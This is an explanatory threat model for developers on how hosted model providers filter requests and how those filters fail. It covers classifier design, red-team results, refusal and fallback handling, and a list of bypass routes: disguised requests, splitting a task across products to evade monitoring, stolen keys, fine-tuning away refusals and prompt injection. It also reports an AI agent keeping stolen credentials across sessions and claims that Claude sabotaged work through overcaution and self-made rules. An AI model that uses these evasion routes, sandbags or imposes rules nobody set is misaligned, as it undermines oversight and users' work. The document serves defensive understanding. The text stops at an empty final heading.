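# Bypassing a model provider's safety filters: a threat model for developers who build on hosted language models

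## What are a provider's safety filters, and who depends on them?

A large language model is a program that produces text, and increasingly takes actions, in response to written instructions. Most companies rent a model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic instead of training their own. The provider runs the model and sells access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A developer uses that access to build a product, such as a homework helper, an insurer's claims assistant, or a code review tool. The person who uses the product, the end user, usually has no contract with the provider and may not know whose model produces the answers.

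Providers forbid some uses of their models, such as building weapons, writing malware and exploiting children, and they run automated checks, called provider-side safety filters, to stop such uses. The term covers every check that a provider runs on requests, answers or accounts, but not the model's tendency to refuse, which comes from training. A bypass is any way to obtain output or actions that the provider meant its safeguards to prevent.

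Every product on a hosted model inherits both the protection of these filters and their gaps. A developer who wants to plan for the gaps needs a threat model, which is a structured account of what needs protection, who might attack it, how they could do so, and which assumptions the defence relies on.

### The path of one request

Take a homework helper for children aged nine to twelve. A girl of ten types a question about volcanoes. Between her keyboard and the answer on her screen there are several points at which someone can check the exchange, and one more afterwards:

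1. The application receives her question. The developer can check it before anything leaves the company's own servers, for instance to remove a home address.
2. The application builds the full request. It joins her sentence to the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) and perhaps to an encyclopaedia article that it has fetched. The developer can check the article too.
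3. The request reaches the provider together with the developer's API key, the secret string that identifies the account and bills its use. The provider can turn away a suspended account, or one without permission to use this model.
4. A classifier, a smaller automated system that scores text for harmfulness and blocks it above a threshold, can score the request.
5. The model processes the request and, because of its training, may decline to answer.
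6. A classifier can score the answer before the provider releases it.
7. The application receives the answer, and the developer can check it before the girl reads it.
8. The provider or a cloud platform may keep a copy and analyse it later beside other traffic from the same account.

The developer controls the beginning and end of this path, and the provider controls most of the middle. Only the developer has the girl's age on record. Unless the developer includes it in the request, the provider cannot tell her from an adult geologist.

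### What each party can see and control

Two other parties can be involved. A cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, resells models from several providers and runs them on its own machines. The author of outside content is whoever wrote a web page, email or file that the application passes to the model. The model reads this author's text even though the author has no account with any of the other parties.

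| Party | What the party can normally see | What the party controls |
|---|---|---|
| End user | Their own messages and the product's answers | The wording of a request; any files they upload |
| Author of outside content | Usually nothing of the exchange | The text of a page, email or file that the model later reads |
| Developer | The whole exchange, the user's history in the product, errors that the provider returns | The product's design and audience, the system prompt, checks before and after the model |
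| Cloud platform | Traffic through its service, stored for some models | Access to the service, its own abuse detection, storage |
| Provider | On direct sales, the text of requests and answers and the account behind them; through a cloud platform, often none of the text | The model's training, the classifiers, the usage rules |

When a developer buys access directly from a provider, the provider sees the developer's account but not the end users. OpenAI offers a partial remedy called the safety identifier, a scrambled code that represents one end user and stays the same across requests. According to OpenAI's advice on safety practices, identifiers help a developer trace abuse to one person and lower the risk that this person's abuse will disrupt access for everyone else. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. If a developer sends none, all of its users' requests look to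 OpenAI as if they came from one customer.

How far back a provider can look for misuse depends on the contract. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs under an arrangement called zero data retention, and they then become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. Microsoft, which sells models through its Foundry platform, uses both software and staff to check prompts and answers for harmful content and patterns of misuse. Some managed customers can apply to modify that monitoring.

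On Amazon Bedrock, who can read customers' prompts and the model's answers changed several times in 2026. In the original design, a provider delivers its model to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, which copies the software into accounts that only AWS staff operate. AWS says providers therefore have no access to prompts and answers. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes classifiers on both inputs and outputs, with no human review and no stored text. AWS might share classifier metrics with a provider, but never the conversations.

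In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required that traffic to it, and to models of similar capability, be retained for 30 days. InfoQ (2026) reported that Bedrock customers who wanted the model had to let their data leave AWS's security boundary, which no earlier model on Bedrock had required. This soon changed. According to a later version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself stores all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days without sharing it with Anthropic, and AWS staff may review whatever the classifiers flag. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, data from Bedrock stays with AWS, but Anthropic itself handles data from a similarly named service, Claude Platform on AWS.

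By November 2026 a third arrangement was in public beta. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards let eligible customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, where automated systems scan them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) says that a suspicious pattern produces a case file for the customer's security team, without prompts or answers in it. It adds that on Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards. Metz reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the data behind it. OpenAI previewed a comparable system in August. It promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to receive only a limited signal about the type of activity, even when its software flags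 something.

These arrangements help protect confidentiality, but they also move work to the customer. If the provider's staff cannot read a flagged conversation, someone at the developer's company has to. A developer who assumes the provider is watching should check which arrangement the contract includes and who reads the alerts.

### The provider's layers

Anthropic describes four layers of safeguards against misuse of Fable 5 for hacking: safety training, classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls. OpenAI describes much the same safeguards in its documentation.

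The provider first trains the model to refuse certain requests. The model keeps this training whichever platform sells it.

Classifiers run alongside the model and check both requests and answers. They can treat users differently. For example, if OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its policies, it may hold back an answer while it runs additional checks, and it sends no text if the answer fails them.

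Account monitoring looks for misuse that a single request may not reveal, such as hundreds of slight variations of one prompt or an operation split into tasks that each look routine. Help Net Security cites a case from Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, in which an AI agent working against roughly 50 organisations delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Monitoring also helps protect customers whose own credentials are stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that such theft is hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. Monitoring can also lead to penalties for the account. If a developer's organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI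 cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

Restricted access loosens filters for customers whom the provider has vetted. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI has a special access programme for the life sciences. These programmes exist because the same request can come from someone malicious or from a legitimate professional, and the provider often can't tell which from the text alone.

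A classifier that checks one exchange at a time will miss a pattern spread over fifty exchanges. Monitoring can detect that pattern, but only if someone has kept the logs.

### Basic terms, with a harmless example

Suppose a provider decides that its model must never reveal the ending of a detective novel, and builds filters to enforce the rule. An online bookshop then builds an assistant on that model.

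A *jailbreak* is a bypass that works through what someone writes to the model. A reader who words a question so that the assistant names the murderer in one novel has found a jailbreak. A *universal jailbreak* is a single reusable jailbreak that unblocks most of the forbidden requests in a domain, such as a wording that works for nearly every detective novel in the shop. Providers take reports of universal jailbreaks much more seriously because the attacker doesn't have to start afresh for each request.

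*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. Suppose the assistant reads customer reviews before recommending a book, and one review includes an instruction to recommend the reviewer's own novel. The injection succeeds if the assistant obeys. It is indirect because the text came from content the model read, not from the person asking, who did nothing wrong. Recommending a bad novel doesn't give away an ending, so it doesn't break the provider's rule, and a filter for endings would not catch it.

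A *false positive* is a harmless request that the filter blocks, such as a question about the year a novel came out. A *false negative* is a harmful request that it lets through, such as a plot summary that names the murderer in the last line. A provider can reduce false negatives, at the expense of more false positives, by deliberately blocking a band of probably harmless requests called the *safety margin*, for example every question about a final chapter. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5's cyber classifiers larger than for its earlier models, and accepts that it will sometimes block ordinary work such as debugging or log analysis. A block is therefore only weak evidence that the user meant harm.

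The bookshop's *threat model* would first list what needs protection (the readers' surprise and the shop's reputation for honest recommendations). It would then list the likely attackers (impatient readers and self-promoting authors) and their routes (the chat box and the reviews). Finally, it would list the shop's assumptions, for example that the provider's filter recognises a novel published last week. The shop cannot inspect the filter, so it has to allow for that assumption being wrong.

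### Why a working filter can still fail a product

A provider writes one set of rules for all its customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to individuals, developers, cloud customers and the end users of other companies' products. Its universal bans cover things that hardly any legitimate developer would want in a product: weapons, attacks on infrastructure, child abuse, fraud and election interference. It also bans sexually explicit content. A developer is responsible for one product and its users, and the range of content appropriate for them may be much narrower than what the provider allows.

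Suppose the girl with the volcano project next asks the homework helper how to mix a rum cocktail from what is in the kitchen. The *Usage Policy* does not forbid cocktail recipes, and a bartender's app on the same model should answer the identical request that the children's product must refuse. A provider's filter that allows the request is working as intended, so this is not a false negative, and the girl needed no jailbreak. The developer can instruct the model to keep to schoolwork, which will often be enough. But if a persistent child talks the model out of that instruction, the provider's filter will not block the recipe, because the provider never meant it to.

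Providers are open about this division of labour. Anthropic restricts its own consumer services to adults. Its *Child safety guidance for developers* reminds developers that they control the product's design, user base and flow of content, and so are best placed to deal with the risks of their own deployment. In its guidelines for organisations that serve minors, Anthropic asks for measures such as age verification, content filtering and monitoring, and describes its own technical aids as "not infallible". OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* likewise requires reasonable steps to keep content age-appropriate, which may include filters and a way to escalate high-risk conversations. It also requires developers to set up zero data retention before processing personal data of children under 13. An awkward side effect is that OpenAI by default keeps less data from the youngest users to review later,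 so developers must do more of the monitoring.

The same gap exists outside children's products. A shop that sells concert tickets worries about automated bulk buying, and a games company worries about cheats. Anthropic places both outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers. Separate classifiers block some of the activities on that out-of-scope list, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. Anthropic also doesn't try to stop people from extracting system prompts, since it publishes its own. A developer who has put confidential discount rules into a system prompt therefore gets no help from Anthropic in keeping them secret.

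A written policy can also include requirements that no filter can check. Anthropic requires products that give someone personal medical or legal advice to have a qualified person review the advice before it is delivered, and to tell the recipient that AI produced it. A filter can't verify that review because a classifier scores only the text, which doesn't show whether a doctor read it.

A provider's filters can also block content that a product needs. AWS gives the examples of police analysts who review threatening messages and health workers who process notes from crisis interventions, and says safety mechanisms cannot tell their legitimate need from malicious intent. A company in such a field may spend more effort on false positives than on attackers.

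Responsibility is less clearly divided between provider and developer than the safety work itself. AWS holds its customers responsible for both their end users' inputs and the model's outputs, and may suspend a customer who breaks its terms or fails to answer its enquiries. Anthropic audits organisations that serve minors and may close the accounts of those with persistently high violation rates. The homework company must therefore give parents a product that refuses the cocktail recipe and keep its account free of requests the provider forbids, including those its users send without its knowledge.

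## How do the filters decide, and what can a developer see or change?

### A score and a threshold

A classifier's score, for example a number between 0 and 1, rises with the estimated chance of harm, and the provider chooses the threshold for blocking. The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. A nurse's blunt question about a fatal dose of a painkiller may score higher than a poisoner's polite one, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful and more harmless requests, and raising it blocks fewer of both.

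How often a filter's flags are correct depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it therefore flags 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

Moving the threshold changes all of these numbers. The middle row below repeats the invented example, and the other two rows use invented figures for a stricter and a more lenient setting.

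| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (lenient) | 80 | 20 | 200 | 29% |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Low (strict) | 99 | 1 | 5,000 | 2% |

In this example, going from the medium to the low threshold stops four more harmful requests a day but also blocks 4,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the four requests could lead to. A provider may well accept this if they are for help with a biological weapon, but probably not if they are for rude jokes.

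In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Suppose the same classifier, at the medium threshold, served a product where one request in 100 was harmful. It would make 9,500 correct flags and 990 false ones, so about 91% of its flags would be correct. A developer therefore can't use a provider's published error rates alone to work out how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on the product's users.

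For most products, a flag is weak evidence of misuse. If the children's homework helper sends 2,000 requests a day and its users are as harmless as those in the first example, the filter will raise about two false alarms a day and make one genuine catch every five days or so, which means a company that suspended every flagged child would mostly suspend innocent children.

### Checking the answer together with the request

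A provider can reduce both kinds of error at once only with a better classifier, one whose scores for harmful and harmless text overlap less. Anthropic has published unusual detail about its attempt, Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to block and what to allow. The original version, from 2025, used one classifier for requests and another for answers. It refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

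*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor and the weakness that led to it. The old answer classifier checked answers without the request. In the bookshop example from the previous section, the answer "the gardener" looks harmless by itself and gives away the ending only if the question was who did it. Attackers had found ways to produce such answers and to scatter a harmful request through an innocent text.

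An *exchange classifier* replaced the request classifier. It scores the request, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, each time with the request as context. It can stop an answer partway through.

To compare the designs, Anthropic paid red-teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's permission, to look for universal jailbreaks. Each tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Anthropic counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate. The second rate is uncertain because it is based on only two vulnerabilities. The two systems also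 protected different Claude models, although Anthropic doubts that this mattered much.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair. A *cascade* reduced the cost by having a cheap classifier screen all traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. The cheap classifier never blocks anything itself, so its false alarms use computing time but don't affect users. This let the designers make it very sensitive, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade ran at less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's cost, though much of the saving came from using a newer, more efficient model for the stronger classifier. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two steps for biology, but its first step only detects whether the text is about biology.

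The last addition was a *probe*, which uses the model's internal state. As a language model processes text, it computes numbers, called activations, that represent the input and output so far. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, the paper's estimate is about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

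It is hard to train a probe that checks an answer as it is generated, because an answer can begin innocently and turn harmful later, while each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A simple training method would teach the probe to flag innocent openings. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word would not trigger a block. On recorded attacks, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier, and combining the two worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different errors.

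In the final system the probe watches every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of them. A separate classifier then scores those, and the system blocks on a weighted average of the two scores. The authors compared all four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
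| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method that got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. This is good evidence that the system is hard to bypass, but Anthropic ran the test on its own product. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort.

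A successful bypass can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that worked on the old design on Claude Opus 4. Its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first attack and to 49% with the second. The difference worried them because someone may find an attack that does less damage.

The 0.05% in the table is the share of traffic that the system flagged, rightly or wrongly, when it scored a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in the background, starting in December 2025. This is not a measured false positive rate, but since nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can hardly be higher. The paper compares this figure with 0.38% for the original system, which makes the improvement look larger than it does in the paper's own table. There, the old design refused 0.073%, and two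 of the newer designs refused less than the final one. The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation, which matters because a provider can run a check on all traffic if it takes little compute.

### Where Anthropic draws the line for Fable 5

However good the classifier, someone has to decide what it should block. In cybersecurity this is awkward, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories:

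| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
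| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, teaching | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic prohibits activities that are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. The high-risk activities are everyday work for security professionals, and their legitimacy depends on who is doing the work and who authorised it.

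The low-risk category overlaps heavily with the safety margin. Anthropic sets the threshold below the score at which it starts to worry, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin also acts as a buffer against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that a minor jailbreak often gets an attacker only into the margin, where the requests were unlikely to do harm anyway.

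In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A company with a code review tool could therefore have seen more blocked requests from one week to the next without changing its own software.

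Later releases moved the other way. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of this drop came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to be used to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them, so the drop doesn't only reflect a more accurate classifier. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and about 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but a count of blocks can't confirm that because it leaves out the harmful requests that got through.

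#### The biology classifier

The safety margin is widest for biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that "What is protein?" triggered the filter, although the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

The person still got an answer because Anthropic's own apps use *fallback*, which means sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. In its launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, which still allows for one in almost one session in twenty. Comparing this with the one flag in 2,000 that Cunningham and colleagues measured gives a rough idea of how much more broadly Anthropic was filtering. The two figures are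 not directly comparable, though, since a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the reason. Legitimate medical research can look very much like weapons research. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone build a biological weapon, and preferred to release the model early with a crude filter rather than hold it back for weeks or months.

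In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and requests for dual-use research. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork should now mostly get through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, so the model remained unsuitable for professional drug research without special access.

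### What the application receives on a block

When a filter blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from another model. A developer who uses the API gets neither automatically. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* (November 2026 version) explains that the API returns a blocked request as a normal, successful response. The response includes a marker that the request was refused and usually the name of a category. It contains no text if the block came before the answer began.

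Developers can easily miss refusals, because most companies monitor their software by counting errors and a refusal isn't counted as one. If a girl asks the homework helper how vaccines work and the biology classifier wrongly blocks her, she may see an empty box while the developer's dashboard shows no errors. Anthropic advises developers to record each refusal as a separate event.

The category tells a developer roughly what went wrong. Four of the five categories cover cybersecurity, biology, work on competing AI models, and other harms. The fifth, "reasoning extraction", covers requests that the model write out its internal reasoning in the answer. It can affect developers who have done nothing suspicious, because an old line in their own system prompt may ask for a scratchpad or a log of the model's thoughts. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and tells developers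 to change the prompt, for example by asking for a short explanation instead. Sometimes a refusal has no category, and software must handle that case too.

The classifiers can also block an answer partway through, because they keep checking while the model writes. Anthropic tells developers to discard the unfinished text. An application that displays words as they arrive therefore needs a way to remove them from the screen.

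Anthropic distinguishes classifier refusals from two other kinds. Requests that fail input checks return an ordinary error. When the model itself declines because of its training, the refusal arrives as normal text, which software can't easily tell from any other answer. But Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes the model's own refusals as carrying the same marker as a classifier block, with a different category. A cautious developer should handle both forms of model refusal.

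Anthropic charges developers for requests blocked before any output if they fall under biology, competing AI models or reasoning extraction. It says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and only where it measures few false positives. It does not charge for such blocks under cybersecurity or general harms, which suggests that it is less sure of them. Every refused request also counts towards the developer's usage limits, so an end user who keeps probing the filters can run up the developer's bill and use up capacity that other users need.

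#### When another model answers

A developer can switch fallback on. In the simplest arrangement, which was still in beta in November, the developer adds a setting to the request, and Anthropic retries a blocked request on the model it recommends for that category. Help Net Security reports that for Fable 5.2 these models are Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The developer can also name up to three models to try in order, which suits a company that has tested its product on particular models and doesn't want an untested one to answer.

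Anthropic discloses the switch in the response, which names the model that produced the answer and marks where one model handed over to another. After a fallback, Anthropic remembers the choice for about an hour and may send later messages in that conversation straight to the substitute. Because no model has refused those messages, the responses carry no handover marker, and a developer can detect the change only from the model's name and the usage record. If the block comes midway through an answer that the application is already displaying, the substitute continues from the existing text, so the reader sees a single answer containing text from both models.

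Anyone measuring the quality of Fable 5 could unknowingly include answers from Opus unless the test records which model produced each one. Inspect, a model-testing tool built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), keeps this record, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains.

Fallback has gaps that appear only under heavy load or in complicated products. It responds to classifier blocks but not to overload, so if the substitute model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal. It doesn't cover requests submitted in bulk for later processing. An agent, a system that uses a model to carry out a series of actions, may make further model calls from inside its tools, and each of those calls needs its own fallback setting.

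### What a developer can change, and with whose permission

Anthropic's classifiers apply to all traffic, and even customers whose data Anthropic does not store can't opt out. A developer can loosen them only by applying for access under a verification programme. For the most capable models, this can mean getting a different product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards in Fable and access to Mythos limited to organisations that apply.

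This basic arrangement is the same whichever cloud company a developer buys Claude through, but Anthropic's automatic fallback isn't available on every platform. Amazon Bedrock shows the same refusal marker and category. In June 2026, according to UK AISI, the fallback worked only on Anthropic's own API. By November it also worked on one of the two versions of Claude sold through Google Cloud, the one that Anthropic manages. On other platforms, developers have to build the retry into their own software, and Anthropic supplies a component for this.

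The table sets these arrangements beside those of OpenAI and Microsoft from the previous section.

| Provider or platform | What a customer can change, and who approves it | What the application receives on a block | Retention for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Vetted life-science customers can apply to OpenAI for special access | No text if an additional check fails; an error if the organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests | Up to 30 days by default; OpenAI can approve zero data retention |
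| Anthropic | Verified customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences get looser filters, with Anthropic's approval | A refusal marker, usually with a category; automatic fallback if the developer turns it on | At least 30 days for the most capable models, with exceptions for eligible customers |
| Amazon Bedrock, for Claude | Anthropic's classifiers stay on | The same marker; the developer's software makes the retry | At least 30 days for the most capable models, stored by AWS |
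| Google Cloud, for Claude | Anthropic's classifiers stay on | The same marker; automatic fallback only on the version that Anthropic manages | At least 30 days for the most capable models |
| Microsoft Foundry | Some managed customers can apply to Microsoft to modify its abuse monitoring | For Claude, the same marker; the developer's software makes the retry | For Claude's most capable models, at least 30 days |

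The rows for the three cloud platforms describe Claude. Google's own Gemini models and the OpenAI models that Microsoft resells have separate filter settings, so a developer who switches models should check every column again. Cloud companies also sell filters that customers can configure, but these are part of the developer's own controls and don't replace the provider's filters.

Data retention is the setting most likely to conflict with a developer's promises to users. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models subject to the 30-day minimum, and by November 2026 these were the three versions of Fable and the three of Mythos. The minimum applies on every platform that offers them. A workspace with access to any of these models can't have zero data retention, even for its traffic to other models. A hospital with strict privacy rules might therefore keep these models out of a workspace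 that handles patient records.

Eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention for a limited time, until they move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which they keep the logs themselves. But Anthropic offers this for a customer's *internal* business applications. Some companies with products built on Claude may pass the option on to their own business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. A company that sells a homework helper to families may not qualify.

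Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers who keep their own logs pay their cloud company to store and move the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Customer-held storage doesn't change the model's behaviour, so a developer who adopts it for privacy should expect just as many blocks.

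### Limits that give no signal

A developer can handle a block or a fallback because the response indicates when one has occurred. For two days in June 2026, Anthropic used a safeguard that gave no such indication.

In Fable 5's system card, the technical document released with the model, Anthropic disclosed that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", meaning building the most advanced language models. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the passage. The examples in the passage included systems for training a new model across many machines and the design of specialised chips. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it was new for the model to give worse help without telling the user.

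Researchers objected strongly. Understanding AI reported that some feared harm to academic work and to tests of the model. Others argued that if Anthropic was willing to do this once, nobody could be sure of any answer from its models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* noted that the stated target was narrower than AI research as a whole. That does little to reassure users who can't tell whether a request fell inside the target.

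Anthropic backed down late on the day after the release. From then on, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. In statements that Willison reproduced, Anthropic apologised and said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard, it said, can be aimed more narrowly and released sooner, with very few false positives. This argument has some merit, since every signal that helps an honest developer also helps an attacker. But when an invisible safeguard makes a mistake, the honest developers it affects have no way of noticing.

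Developers can't notice a silently weakened answer because it looks like an ordinary one. The response has a success status, the expected model name and plausible text. Language models also give different answers to the same request, and some of those answers are bad anyway, so one poor answer is not evidence of a hidden limit.

A developer could look for a hidden limit by running a fixed set of tasks repeatedly. Suppose the model normally solves 80% of them and the limit reduces this to 70%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real drop), the developer would need about 290 runs before the change and another 290 after it. This works only if the test tasks trigger the limit. If the limit affects one task in a hundred, the success rate falls from 80% to 79.9%, and no realistic number of runs would show it.

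A dispute in November 2026 showed how long the suspicion can last. Several developers claimed that Claude was sabotaging their work across a range of uses, including AI research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, an article from the Vietnamese news site Soha, reports the reply from Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team. He denied that Claude was trained to sabotage anything, but admitted that Anthropic had weakened answers on AI research in Fable 5's first two days. He also confirmed that Fable 5.2 has limited abilities in AI research, but said that this differs from secretly spoiling someone's work. He attributed the behaviour users described to excessive caution, with the model holding too rigidly to rules it had made up during long tasks. He said the same thing happened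 with models that had no limits on AI research.

Some of the evidence against Claude was weak. One developer had challenged the model about its work, and it had admitted a mistake. Drew Breunig, the founder of a software company, pointed out that this proves nothing, because chatbots nearly always apologise when challenged, even if they were right. But the developers had little better evidence. An ordinary error, an overcautious model and a deliberate limit can all produce the same bad answer, and only the provider has the records needed to tell which one caused it.

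## What counts as a bypass, and how is its seriousness rated?

When a filter blocks a request, the developer's software receives a refusal marker or an error. When a bypass succeeds, the software receives a response with a success status that looks like any other. Developers therefore need to know in advance which kinds of bypass show up in their own records and which show up only in the provider's.

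### Six things that can fail

| What fails | What happens, in general | A possible consequence | What the developer can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model or classifier misjudges a request | Someone disguises a forbidden request as something acceptable | The bookshop's assistant names the murderer | The conversation, if the developer keeps it and someone reads it |
| No check covers the whole task | Someone divides the work into requests that each look routine | A reader pieces together an ending from twenty innocent answers | The pattern, if all the requests came through this product and the developer can link them to one user |
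| The account check | An outsider uses another company's API key | A banned person carries on under an honest company's name | Unexpected usage and charges, but usually not the text |
| A setting in the application | Someone at the developer's company turns a filter down or leaves it off | A children's product runs with a filter meant for adults | The setting itself, at any time |
| The model's trained refusals | A company trains a copy of the model further on its own examples, and the copy refuses less | A customer service assistant answers requests that the original model would decline | The change, but only by testing the copy's refusals against the original's |
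| The model's ability to tell instructions from content | An outsider plants instructions in a page or file that the model reads | An assistant sends a customer's records to a stranger | The planted text and the resulting action, if the application records both |

A weakened setting is the easiest bypass for a developer to find, since it is in the developer's own account. A stolen key is much harder to investigate because the thief's requests go straight to the provider without passing through the product, so the developer sees a growing bill but no conversations to explain it. Dividing a task into parts can keep both developers and providers from detecting it. If someone spreads the parts over three companies' products, each company sees only a fragment, and if the products run on different providers' models, no provider sees the whole task either.

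Customised training is easy to overlook for a different reason. A company that retrains a model to answer insurance questions will naturally test whether its answers have improved, but that test doesn't show whether the model has also become more willing to help with fraud.

Outside content counts as a bypass only when it leads the model to do something the provider meant to prevent. Success rates vary widely by model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates within 15 attacks ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

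Many definitions in use are narrower than the one in this table. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* defines a jailbreak as user input intended to get round safety constraints. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes disguised requests and tasks broken into smaller steps. Neither description covers a stolen key or a lowered setting, which require no unusual input. Anthropic treats "bypass" and "jailbreak" as synonyms in its posts on Fable 5. The rating schemes described below also grade only jailbreaks, so they have no severity level for a stolen key.

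### What does not count

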